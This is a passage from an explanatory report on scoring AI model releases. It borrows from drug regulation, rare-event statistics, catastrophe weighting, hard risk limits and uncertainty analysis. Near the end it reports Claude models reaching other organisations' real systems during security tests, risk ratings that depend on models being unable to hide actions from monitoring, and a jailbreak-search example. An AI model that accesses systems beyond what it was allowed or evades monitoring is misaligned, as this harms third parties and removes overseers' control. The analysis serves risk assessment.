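Regulators also differ among themselves. *Expedited Approval in Oncology* (Pignatti, Josephson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey on when a cancer drug deserves early approval on incomplete evidence, which 60 of 351 invited European assessors and experts completed. The scenarios varied in how many patients responded to the drug, how long the response lasted, how toxic the drug was and how soon further data would arrive. The participants fell into three groups, which the paper calls supportive, pragmatic and cautious. All three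 gave similar importance to toxicity and to the timing of further data, but they disagreed about how much the drug's effect on tumours should count. A toxic drug that shrank many tumours could therefore win approval from one panel of regulators and not from another.

### A draft standard for preference studies

Drug regulators are still working out what makes a good preference study. On 19 November 2025 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, endorsed a draft guideline, E22. The draft, available as FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, lists choice experiments and swing weighting as possible methods. Researchers can choose the method but have to justify their choice.

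Several of its recommendations would apply just as well to a survey about AI. The survey should cover the range of values that researchers expect in trials, because they generally shouldn't extrapolate beyond it. If a developer asked people about 50 to 200 harmful answers per million conversations, their responses would be a poor guide to how they would feel about 2,000. Researchers should describe each feature neutrally and check that people understand the numbers. They should also watch for participants who rush, ignore some features or fill in the survey more than once, and for fake participants generated by AI.

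The draft also states that the sample should normally represent the patients for whom the company wants approval, and that the preferences of carers or health professionals can't replace theirs. These points are harder to apply to AI models. For a drug, they keep attention on the people who will take it, but a similar sample of a model's users would leave out most of the people its misuse could hurt.

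E22 was still not final in late 2026. In June, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies* that European groups had asked how researchers could adapt a study from one region for use in another, and that a large drug industry group wanted room for carers' views. The ICH's expert group will consider the comments, according to EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E22 Guideline*. *ICH E22*, a session description from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, gives 2027 as the expected date of the final version.

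### Harm to people who never took the drug

The FDA normally weighs a drug's benefits and risks for the patients described on its label. It makes an exception for opioid painkillers because so many people misuse them. Under the FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019), a draft guidance for drug companies, reviewers also consider misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose among people who never had a prescription, such as a patient's children or visitors to the house.

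Reviewers therefore consider the colour or flavour of a tablet if it might attract a child. Companies should supply evidence from emergency departments, poison control centres, police data and online forums where people discuss how to misuse the drug. Reviewers assess marginal risk by comparing the drug's wider risks with those of painkillers already on sale.

They also ask whether a safeguard could make things worse. Some companies make tablets that are hard to crush and snort, but people may inject the drug instead, which is more dangerous and can spread HIV and hepatitis. An AI developer could ask the same about a strict filter, which might send some users to a downloadable model with no safeguards.

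The guidance contains no weights. Reviewers have to judge how much pain relief for patients would justify one more overdose in someone else. A survey of patients couldn't settle this, because a man with severe back pain can say what risk of addiction he would accept for himself but has no special authority to accept a risk for someone else.

The FDA has been working on this problem for a decade. In 2016 it asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to help it rethink how it weighs opioids' benefits and risks. Their 2017 report recommended an approach that covers the whole system. The consumer group Public Citizen called the resulting draft "woefully inadequate" in its *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance for Industry Entitled "Opioid Analgesic Drugs"*, complaining that the FDA had listed general factors instead of telling companies exactly what evidence to provide.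 The current version, the FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (May 2026), is still a non-binding draft.

According to Pink Sheet's *Beyond Individual Patients*, the agency can also consider wider public health for some other drugs, including treatments for infectious diseases, but it seems to have done so only reluctantly. An AI developer can cite these cases as precedent for including third parties in its table, but can learn little from them about how heavily to weigh the harm.

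Cancer screening is a better model for a survey. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues asked two samples of the British public to choose between outcomes for a whole population. Screening would prevent some cancers and deaths, but some people would get false results or a diagnosis of a cancer that would never have troubled them. Respondents had to weigh a benefit to some people against a harm to others, without knowing which group they would be in. A survey about releasing an AI model would need to ask the same kind of question.

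### Who could supply weights for an AI model

Users are the easiest people for a developer to reach, and they know what a completed task is worth to them. They also bear some of the harm, for example when a model gives dangerous advice about drugs. But if the developer asked them how many completed tasks they would give up to prevent a fraud, it would be asking them to trade their own benefit for a stranger's safety, and many might not give up much.

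The people most exposed to a system can be more cautious about it than everyone else. In experiments on AI that processes welfare claims, which might be faster but less accurate than officials, claimants were more averse to AI than non-claimants, whatever the balance of speed and accuracy. A government that asked only non-claimants would have overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the system. A bank's customers might likewise be more cautious than its software engineers about a model that can hack.

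The general public includes both users and possible victims, which is a strong reason to survey it, but its opinion of AI has become more negative. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 34% of respondents said that AI's potential benefits outweighed its risks and 64% said the opposite, compared with 45% and 52% two years earlier, so weights from a 2024 survey might already be out of date. The poll also can't be used to set an exchange rate between helpfulness and harm, because someone who thinks AI does more harm than good overall may still want a hospital to have a particular model. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks, and benefits* (Dolan, 2025) describes research suggesting that people's opinion of AI depends more on how useful they think it is than on how much they fear harm. If so, their answers may depend heavily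 on which uses the survey describes.

Existing choice experiments on AI mostly cover particular uses. In *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment*, 533 people representative of the Australian population chose between AI systems for planning cancer treatment. They were willing to pay for more oversight and for saving time, but they fell into four groups with distinct preferences, so an average would have described many of them badly. Ehret, in *Public preferences for governing AI technology*, used a similar method in several countries to study when people want governments to restrict or ban AI. Neither survey measures how much help from a general-purpose model people would give up to prevent a certain amount of misuse by others, which is the number the invented company needs.

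The company could run its own choice experiment. In one question, respondents might choose between a model that completes 75% of tasks and gives 120 harmful answers per million conversations, and a model that completes 72% and gives 50. Many respondents would read both harm figures as "very low". The company could give yearly totals of 12,000 and 5,000 instead, but these might alarm someone who doesn't know they come from 100 million conversations. Respondents would also need to know what a harmful answer typically leads to, and the company itself isn't sure.

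Experts know more than most people about how often AI systems go wrong, so they should help to estimate the harms. It is less clear whether their weights deserve priority. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026), a PsyPost article, describes a survey in which AI experts and members of the public rated 71 possible developments. On average, the experts saw lower personal risks and greater benefits. They may be better informed, or they may like the technology they work on and expect to gain from it. Their expertise is a good reason to trust them if the disagreement is about how often something will go wrong, but not if it is about how bad a wrongful arrest is compared with an hour of saved work. A developer can separate the two kinds of disagreement by giving both groups the same estimates and asking only for weights.

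Legislators have a better claim to decide for people who disagree, because voters can remove them. They already make such trade-offs when they set speed limits. But they act slowly compared with companies that release several models a year, and they rarely put a number on a trade-off. A model may also have users and victims in countries whose legislators had no say. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of opinion research, found that general trust in governments is often not high.

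The developer knows the model best, can set the weights quickly and is responsible for the release, but it also profits from the release. GovAI found only low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves, so weights set by the developer alone are unlikely to persuade outsiders.

The company could collect weights from several groups and calculate a score with each set, instead of picking one group. Health researchers planned to do this for programmes that coordinate care for people with several illnesses. *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe* describes a plan to collect weights from five groups of stakeholders, using both choice experiments and swing weighting.

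Large differences between groups may not change the decision. Suppose users would give up 1,000 completed tasks to avoid one harmful answer, and possible victims would give up 10,000. Any weight between about 430 and 12,000 favours restricted release, so both groups' weights lead to the same choice.

Combining the answers is harder when they fall outside that range. Suppose 80% of people would give up 300 tasks and the other 20% would give up 13,000. The majority wants full release and the minority wants the company to hold. The median answer is 300, which points to full release, but the average is 2,840, which points to restricted release, an option nobody in the survey ranked first. Restricted release may be a fair compromise, but the company would have to defend it as one, because the survey doesn't determine how much the minority's safety should count against the majority's convenience.

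## Rare and catastrophic harms

The invented company's scores so far leave out the last row of its table, the added chance of contributing to an event that kills a million people. Its experts estimate that chance at 1 in 10,000 a year for full release and 1 in a million a year for restricted release. Including this row in the scores would mean multiplying its weight by these guesses, which testing can do little to improve.

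### What clean tests can rule out

Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times and never sees a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean runs. Even then, a company with 100 million conversations a year could have nearly 10,000 failures.

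Tests with few attempts can therefore mislead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6 did not complete the attack in any of 10 attempts. The paper gives its success rate as below 5%, but ten failures only rule out rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the model will face in use, but attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in 100,000 gets a model to give weapon instructions. A tester who tries 30,000 random phrasings has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the tester can correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. An attacker whose software tries a million phrasings will almost certainly find one that works, and can then use it every time and share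 it.

For a catastrophe, each trial is a whole year of release, so the company would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000.

### Natalizumab

Drug regulators also miss rare harms before approval. Natalizumab (Tysabri) is a drug for multiple sclerosis (MS). Jones and Katz describe how their FDA division handled it in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, applied for approval in May 2004 with five large trials involving about 4,000 patients. The FDA approved the drug on 23 November. By then about 1,100 MS patients had taken it for a year or more, and nobody had recognised a case of PML, the brain infection that later ended sales of efalizumab.

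If 1,100 patients take a drug with no known case of a given harm, the true rate could still be up to 2.7 per 1,000 by the 3/*n* rule. These patients also provide little evidence about the effects of taking the drug for much longer than the trials lasted.

Within weeks of natalizumab's approval, Biogen Idec reported PML in two MS patients from a long-term trial. Both had taken the drug for more than two years alongside another MS drug, and one died. A third patient, who had Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, died after eight doses. Biogen Idec withdrew natalizumab in February 2005, and the FDA halted all trials of it.

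The company then searched its trial records for cases it had missed and found none. In March 2006 the FDA's advisory committee voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back because it was so effective against MS relapses. The FDA agreed on 5 June. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency called this a "rare" decision and acknowledged that the drug would cause more deaths. In its *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, the agency admitted nobody could predict who would get PML and that it didn't know whether longer treatment increased the risk.

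Natalizumab returned under a restricted programme called TOUCH. The drug was meant for patients who had responded poorly to other MS treatments or couldn't tolerate them. Every patient, prescriber and infusion centre had to register. Staff went through a checklist before each infusion, and if any answer suggested a problem, they needed the prescriber's permission to continue. If a centre didn't return a patient's checklist, the company generally stopped sending the drug for that patient.

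As more people took natalizumab, the total number of PML cases rose from 42 by March 2010 to 566 by June 2015, according to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*. But follow-up showed that the risk was highest for patients treated for more than two years and those who had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. PML comes from the JC virus, which at least half of adults carry without symptoms. In January 2012 the FDA allowed the sale of a blood test for antibodies to the virus. The risks below are from *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025). The antibody index measures how strongly a patient tests positive.

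| Patients taking natalizumab | Risk of PML |
|---|---|
| All patients worldwide, up to February 2024 | 3.43 in 1,000 |
| No antibodies | 1 in 10,000 |
| Antibody index below 1.5 | 1 in 5,882 |
| Antibody index above 1.5 | 1 in 855 |
| Antibody index above 1.5, after 24 to 48 months of treatment | 1 in 113 |

The rows come from different studies and probably cover different lengths of treatment, which would explain why the worldwide average is higher than most of the figures below it. The test still separates patients whose risks differ nearly ninetyfold. It misses some infections, and in one study 10.9% of patients who started without antibodies developed them during treatment, so doctors repeat the test about every six months.

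Natalizumab could return to the market because its harm could be measured and monitored, and affected only the people taking it. Doctors can diagnose PML, and the register gave the FDA the number of patients treated and the number of cases. Infusion centres could stop treatment for one patient without taking the drug away from everyone else. It is less clear how many cases the programme prevented, and Jones and Katz end their presentation by asking, "Does it really help?"

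A developer that runs a model on its own computers could handle ordinary misuse in much the same way, by registering users, counting incidents, closing accounts and gradually learning which users need stricter safeguards. But the FDA used hundreds of cases of PML to learn which patients were at risk, and nobody can learn that way from events that kill a million people, most of whom never agreed to the risk.

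### Expected deaths

The simplest way to include a catastrophe in a score is to multiply its probability by its size. Expected deaths are then 100 a year under full release and 1 a year under restricted release.

To compare these deaths with the benefits, the company needs a dollar value for preventing one death. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), an economics working paper, gives about $10 million as a typical American value. Restricted release completes 12 million more tasks a year than hold, so its benefits outweigh one expected death if each task is worth more than about 83 cents. Full release completes another 3 million tasks but adds 99 expected deaths, so each of those tasks would have to be worth at least $330. These calculations leave out over-refusal and ordinary harmful answers.

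The trouble is that the experts aren't sure of the 1 in 10,000. Suppose they think the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. This means it is as likely to be between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. With *a* and *b* as the two ends of the range, the mean is

$$\frac{b-a}{\ln(b/a)} = \frac{0.001 - 0.000001}{\ln 1000} \approx 0.000145.$$

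| Chance under full release | Expected deaths a year | Task value needed to prefer full to restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest: 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | $0 |
| Median: about 1 in 32,000 | 32 | $102 |
| Company's table: 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $330 |
| Mean: about 1 in 6,900 | 145 | $479 |
| Highest: 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $3,330 |

The mean is the right figure for calculating expected deaths, but it depends mostly on the top of the range. Chances above 1 in 10,000 make up a third of the range and account for 90% of the expected deaths. If the experts thought the chance could be as high as 1 in 100, the mean would rise from 145 deaths to about 1,090. Extending the bottom of the range to 1 in 10 million would only lower it to 109. The score therefore depends heavily on the highest chance the experts are willing to consider, and they have the least evidence about that end of the range.

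The company has also listed only one size of catastrophe. Suppose disasters ten times as large are one-fifth as likely. If disasters that kill 1,000 people contribute 1 expected death a year, those that kill a million contribute 8, and those that kill a billion contribute 64. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, because the probability of extreme events falls slowly as their size increases.

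The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that fat tails could undermine the cost-benefit analysis of climate change. In his model, past data are too limited to rule out a fat tail, and the loss of welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss can then be infinite, which would justify spending almost anything to avoid the risk. Critics such as William Nordhaus replied that this result requires special assumptions about both the probabilities and the losses. In the example above, the invented company's expected loss is finite because deaths can't exceed the world's population. But including disasters that kill a billion people raises the total from 15 expected deaths to 127, so the estimate depends heavily on the largest disaster included.

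Climate scientists at least know what to measure, but *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can list all the possible catastrophes from advanced AI. The paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. With the paper's method, the company could include more catastrophes in its score and better justify its numbers, but it would still miss any that nobody imagined.

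### Extra weight for large disasters

By expected value, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is as bad as 100 certain deaths. Many people think the gamble is worse, because a society can recover from 100 deaths but may not recover from a very large disaster.

The company could raise the number of deaths in each event to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.2, one death still counts as 1, but a million deaths count as about 16 million. Restricted release is then better than hold only if a task is worth more than about $13, instead of 83 cents. With a power of 1.5, the task would have to be worth $833, and the company would probably hold.

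The company cannot determine which power to use by testing the model. There is also a moral objection to any power above 1. With a power of 1.2, the company would rather accept 15 separate accidents that each kill one person than a 1 in a million chance of a million deaths, even though the expected toll of that chance is one death. If large disasters are worse because hospitals and food supplies collapse, the company can add the resulting deaths to its estimate. The extra weight then covers only what makes a large disaster worse beyond those deaths, such as the loss of a whole culture or of future generations.

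### How much risk could growth justify?

So far the benefits have been completed tasks. If AI made everyone much richer, a considerable risk might be worth taking. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, models this choice for AI as a whole, and the figures here come from the 2023 working paper. Suppose AI raises economic growth to a rate *g* of 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a probability δ of ending humanity. Society should keep using AI as long as

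$$\delta \times v(c) \le g,$$

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them relative to more consumption, and eventually the growth is no longer worth the risk.

How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

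If the yearly risk is 1%, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption is 55 times as high and the total risk of extinction is about 1 in 3. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If γ is 3, the total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start, for any of these values of γ.

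In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the technology. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because it can make people only so much better off. Longer lives justify much more risk. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and in this model extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

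Jones doesn't claim that any of these risks is acceptable. His model leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer, which is often the main reason to delay a release. It also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although Jones notes that many people would disagree. For a company scoring a single release, the model is mainly useful as a reason to distrust precise scores, since two managers who agree on every forecast could accept risks as different as 35% and 1.9% because they disagree about γ.

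### Measuring the worst cases

Financial firms often look at the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, apply this measure to language models. They gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three AI judges scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. With each score *h* between 0 and 1, the overall harm of an answer is

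$$L = -\sum_i \ln(1-h_i),$$

which rises steeply as any score approaches 1.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average harm score than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 compared with 0.463) but a higher score on its worst 5% of prompts (3.78 compared with 3.50). A developer that allowed a score of no more than 3.6 on the worst 5% would reject Claude 3.5 Sonnet and accept Gemini 1.5 Pro, despite its higher average. Abhishek and colleagues suggest this kind of cut-off but caution that some models with similar scores are statistically indistinguishable.

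They also argue that averages hide differences in the worst cases, but their results give this limited support. Ranking the 11 models by average harm gives the same order as ranking them by the worst 5%, apart from those two neighbours. The models also differ more in average harm, where the highest value is about 14 times the lowest, than in the worst cases, where it is 5 times the lowest. A model can get a good score by refusing, so a developer would still have to measure helpfulness separately.

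The worst 5% of 901 prompts is about 45 answers, far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000. Applying CVaR to the company's estimated deaths per year instead doesn't help much either, because a catastrophe happens in far fewer than 5% of years. Averaging over the worst 5% therefore just multiplies the expected deaths by 20, giving 2,000 for full release and 20 for restricted release. For the worst 0.01% of years, the figures would be a million and 10,000. The company would have to choose the percentage, and that choice works like the extra weight in the previous calculation.

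### Hard limits

With a hard limit, the company doesn't have to decide how many completed tasks would outweigh a catastrophe. If the limit is a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of contributing to a million deaths, full release is ruled out, and the company compares restricted release with hold on the other rows.

Other industries have such limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* reports that US space launch rules cap the risk at 1 in 10,000 per launch for the public and 1 in a million for the person most at risk. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

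The company can't use these British figures unchanged. Under full release, 100 expected deaths a year among 8 billion people is a risk of about 1 in 80 million for each person. If the company applied the figures to each person's risk, full release would easily pass, despite the 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths. A limit on catastrophes has to cover the size of the whole event as well as the risk to each person.

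It also has to specify which estimate counts. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, full release would pass on the median of the experts' range and fail on the mean, while the figure in the table would equal the limit. The EU's code for AI companies requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, later improvements in the model, and users who get around its safeguards. They find that developers' frameworks often lack such a margin.

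When a risk falls between the two British nuclear limits, the operator must make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This principle is also useful for AI. Suppose a new filter would halve the chance of a catastrophe under full release but prevent the model from completing a million tasks a year. The filter would prevent 50 expected deaths, worth $500 million at the earlier exchange rate, so the company should add it unless each lost task is worth more than $500. Under restricted release, the same filter would prevent only half an expected death, so the company should add it only if each lost task is worth less than $5.

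ALARP requires the company to look for cheap ways to reduce risk, even when its estimates are rough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers neglect this part of safety engineering and rely too much on finding no problems before release. An aircraft's safety comes from its engineers' decisions throughout development, not just from testing. But ALARP alone can't determine whether to release a model, because a model can still be too dangerous after its developer has taken every practicable precaution. For this reason, the nuclear industry also sets an upper limit on risk.

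### The case against hard limits

Any limit is somewhat arbitrary. The company would reject a model with a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 even if it could help to cure a common cancer, but would consider one at 0.9 in 100,000 that only wrote better advertisements. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, and few people would abolish them for that reason. A more serious problem is that a limit on each model doesn't control the total risk. If 20 developers each released one model at the limit, and the risks were independent, the combined chance would be about 1 in 5,000 a year.

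A hard limit on the risk from release can also make a company overlook the harm of withholding a model. A limit of one PML case per 1,000 patients would have kept natalizumab off the market, even though the FDA's advisers unanimously thought patients should have it. Withholding an AI model might itself increase the chance of a catastrophe, because defenders couldn't use it to repair flaws in, say, a power grid's software. The company's table gives the hold option an added risk of zero by definition, so the company should subtract any protection that restricted or full release provides from that option's risk. When every option is still above the limit, the limit no longer helps and the company has to choose the least dangerous one.

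The hardest problem is verification. Aviation regulators can draw on millions of flights and on tests of individual parts, but nobody can observe an AI release for long enough to confirm that a harm has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. In an example from GovAI's summary of the paper, the chance of criminals using a model to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The summary describes these limits as more principled than limits on what a model can do, but harder to evaluate. Developers can use them indirectly, by working out which abilities would create too much risk and then testing for those abilities.

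### Proposed limits for AI

Developers had few numerical limits on risk at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, both numerical. OpenAI says how much damage counts as severe, but not what probability of it would be acceptable. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead uses "red lines", outcomes that would require a developer to suspend a model's development or release. None of the 18 models tested had crossed one.

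Anterola and colleagues go further and propose common minimum limits for all developers. For cyberattacks, they estimate how much harm a model adds in a year:

$$\text{added harm} = s \times \sum_j \left(N_j P_j h_j - N_j^0 P_j^0 h_j^0\right)$$

For each type of attack *j*, *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the damage if it does. Terms marked 0 are the values without AI. The factor *s* depends on who has access to the model. It is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's service, lower for vetted access, and possibly above 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify.

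Cybercrime already causes about $500 billion of damage a year, by the estimate they use. For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they calculate that keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require an *s* of about 0.015, and keeping it below $500 million would require about 0.0074. Full public access would therefore add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. To meet either limit, a developer would need to show that its vetting and safeguards remove more than 98% of that harm.

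The paper acknowledges that these numbers are illustrative. The attack volumes, success rates and access factors are largely its own assumptions, and the $500 billion estimate of existing damage could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, not a year's total. Even with the lowest figure for existing damage, public access would exceed the limit, adding about $13 billion a year. Whether vetted access would stay under the limit depends on the assumptions. For biology, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number.

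The lowest proposed limit for cyberattacks doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the whole 32-step network attack within a fixed computing budget and a preset number of attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while no model from before 2026 had succeeded.

To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This doesn't work, because their method puts the lower end above zero after a single success (about 0.25% for one success in 10 attempts). The rule can also miss dangerous models, since a model that succeeds a tenth of the time has a 35% chance of failing all 10 attempts. More attempts would reduce that chance, and requiring a lower end of, say, 5% would prevent a single success in 10 from triggering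 the rule.

Outside testers could already check such a limit, but nobody has the power to enforce it across companies. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for exceeding an industry-wide limit.

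## Deciding when the numbers are uncertain

The invented company's weighted score puts restricted release first at 0.655, ahead of full release at 0.58 and hold at 0.47. Every number behind those scores could be wrong, but an error matters only if correcting it would put a different option first. If that could happen, the company can test more before it decides, or start with a step it can reverse.

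The measurements behind a deployment score may be off because they cover only a sample of tasks and requests. The score's weights may not reflect what people care about. The tests may also fail to predict what happens after release, for instance because attackers try things the testers didn't.

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the model completes 75% of 1,800 randomly chosen tasks, the 95% interval runs from 73% to 77%. With a million tasks, the interval would be within 0.1 percentage points of the estimate, but the company still wouldn't know whether next year's customers will have the same kinds of tasks.

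### Changing one estimate, or all of them

The simplest check is to change one estimate and keep the others fixed. The table does this with the managers' original weights, using invented ranges.

| Estimate changed | Change | Lead of restricted over full release |
|---|---|---|
| Task success, either option | 2 points up or down | 0.035 to 0.115 |
| Over-refusal, either option | 2 points up or down | 0.055 to 0.095 |
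| Harmful answers per million, restricted release | 20 up or down | 0.025 to 0.125 |
| Harmful answers per million, full release | 50 up or down | −0.05 to 0.20 |

Only the last estimate can reverse the ranking by itself. Full release moves ahead if it gives fewer than 90 harmful answers per million conversations rather than the estimated 120, so the company should spend its remaining testing time on that figure.

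This check misses the effect of changing two numbers at once. Restricted release still scores higher if it completes 70% of tasks instead of 72%, and it still does if full release gives 100 harmful answers instead of 120. If both are true, full release scores higher by 0.015.

A Monte Carlo simulation can catch such cases. It draws all the estimates at random from their plausible ranges, recalculates the scores and repeats this thousands of times. If each change in the table is about two standard errors and the errors are independent, restricted release comes first in about 84% of draws and full release in nearly all the others.

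Independence is a strong assumption. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which thezvi goes through, estimates the danger from new biological weapons much worse than COVID-19. Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon within a decade at 5% to 20%. The product of the three high ends is 400 times the product of the three low ends. The overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade.

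If the three chances are independent and each is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 1 in 600. But thezvi objects that a group that expects to succeed is much more likely to try. If the three chances are always high or low together, the average doubles to about 1 in 300.

### Changing the weights

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) draws the weights at random as well as the estimates, ranks the options after each draw, and reports how often each one came first. An analyst can therefore use it before anyone has agreed on weights. The table shows the results for the invented company, with its estimates held fixed and the catastrophe row left out.

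| Weights drawn | Hold first | Restricted first | Full first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of weights, all equally likely | 18.9% | 20.6% | 60.5% |
| The same, with the range for harmful answers widened from 200 to 1,000 | 3.4% | 3.5% | 93.2% |
| Harmful answers count most, then task success, then over-refusal | 5.8% | 87.8% | 6.4% |
| Task success counts most, then harmful answers, then over-refusal | 0% | 24.0% | 76.0% |

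The 60.5% in the first row is the share of all possible weights that put full release first. It is not the chance that full release is the right choice, because nobody picks their values at random. Full release does best on two of the three criteria, so it comes first whenever those two have a lot of weight. On average, the weights that put it first give over-refusal more than twice the weight of harmful answers, which few managers would defend.

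The weights under which restricted release ranks first average 33% for task success, 11% for over-refusal and 56% for harmful answers. The managers' weights are close, at 40%, 10% and 50%.

The percentages depend on the ranges, as a single weighted score does. Widening only the range for harmful answers raises full release's share to 93.2%.

The last two rows are more useful. Even if the managers agree only that harmful answers matter most and over-refusal least, restricted release comes first for 87.8% of the weights that fit that order, so they may not need to argue about exact weights.

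Van Valkenhoef, Tervonen and colleagues (2012) used SMAA in *Multicriteria benefit-risk assessment using network meta-analysis* to compare four antidepressants with a placebo. With no information about preferences, a wide range of weights favoured the placebo. When they used a clinical expert's judgement of what mattered for different patients, the drugs were worthwhile for people with severe depression, but the placebo was probably the best option for people with mild depression. The evidence was too uncertain to show clearly which of the four drugs was best.

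### When the tests mislead

Random draws don't help if the real error lies outside the ranges. In its August report, Anthropic tried to allow for such errors in words by raising its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised the rating because of greater uncertainty rather than new evidence of danger, and senior staff disagreed about the change.

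The uncertainty came from incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth was in transcripts that search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

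A mistake in one assumption can also affect many estimates at once. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, explains that Anthropic breaks the risk into the probability of each kind of misalignment, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would miss. Several of the low ratings rely on the same claim, that models probably can't hide their actions from Anthropic's monitoring. If that claim is wrong, all of those ratings are wrong, and a simulation that drew each factor independently would understate the risk.

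Outside review doesn't remove this problem if the reviewers see only the developer's account. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review of the misalignment section solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. thezvi also points out that "very low" and "low" have no strict definitions, so readers can't tell how much extra uncertainty the new rating represents.

The missing bioweapon filters are a simpler case. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking filters didn't run on conversations in the systems it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, mostly to open-ended conversations, and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records that would have shown the problem.

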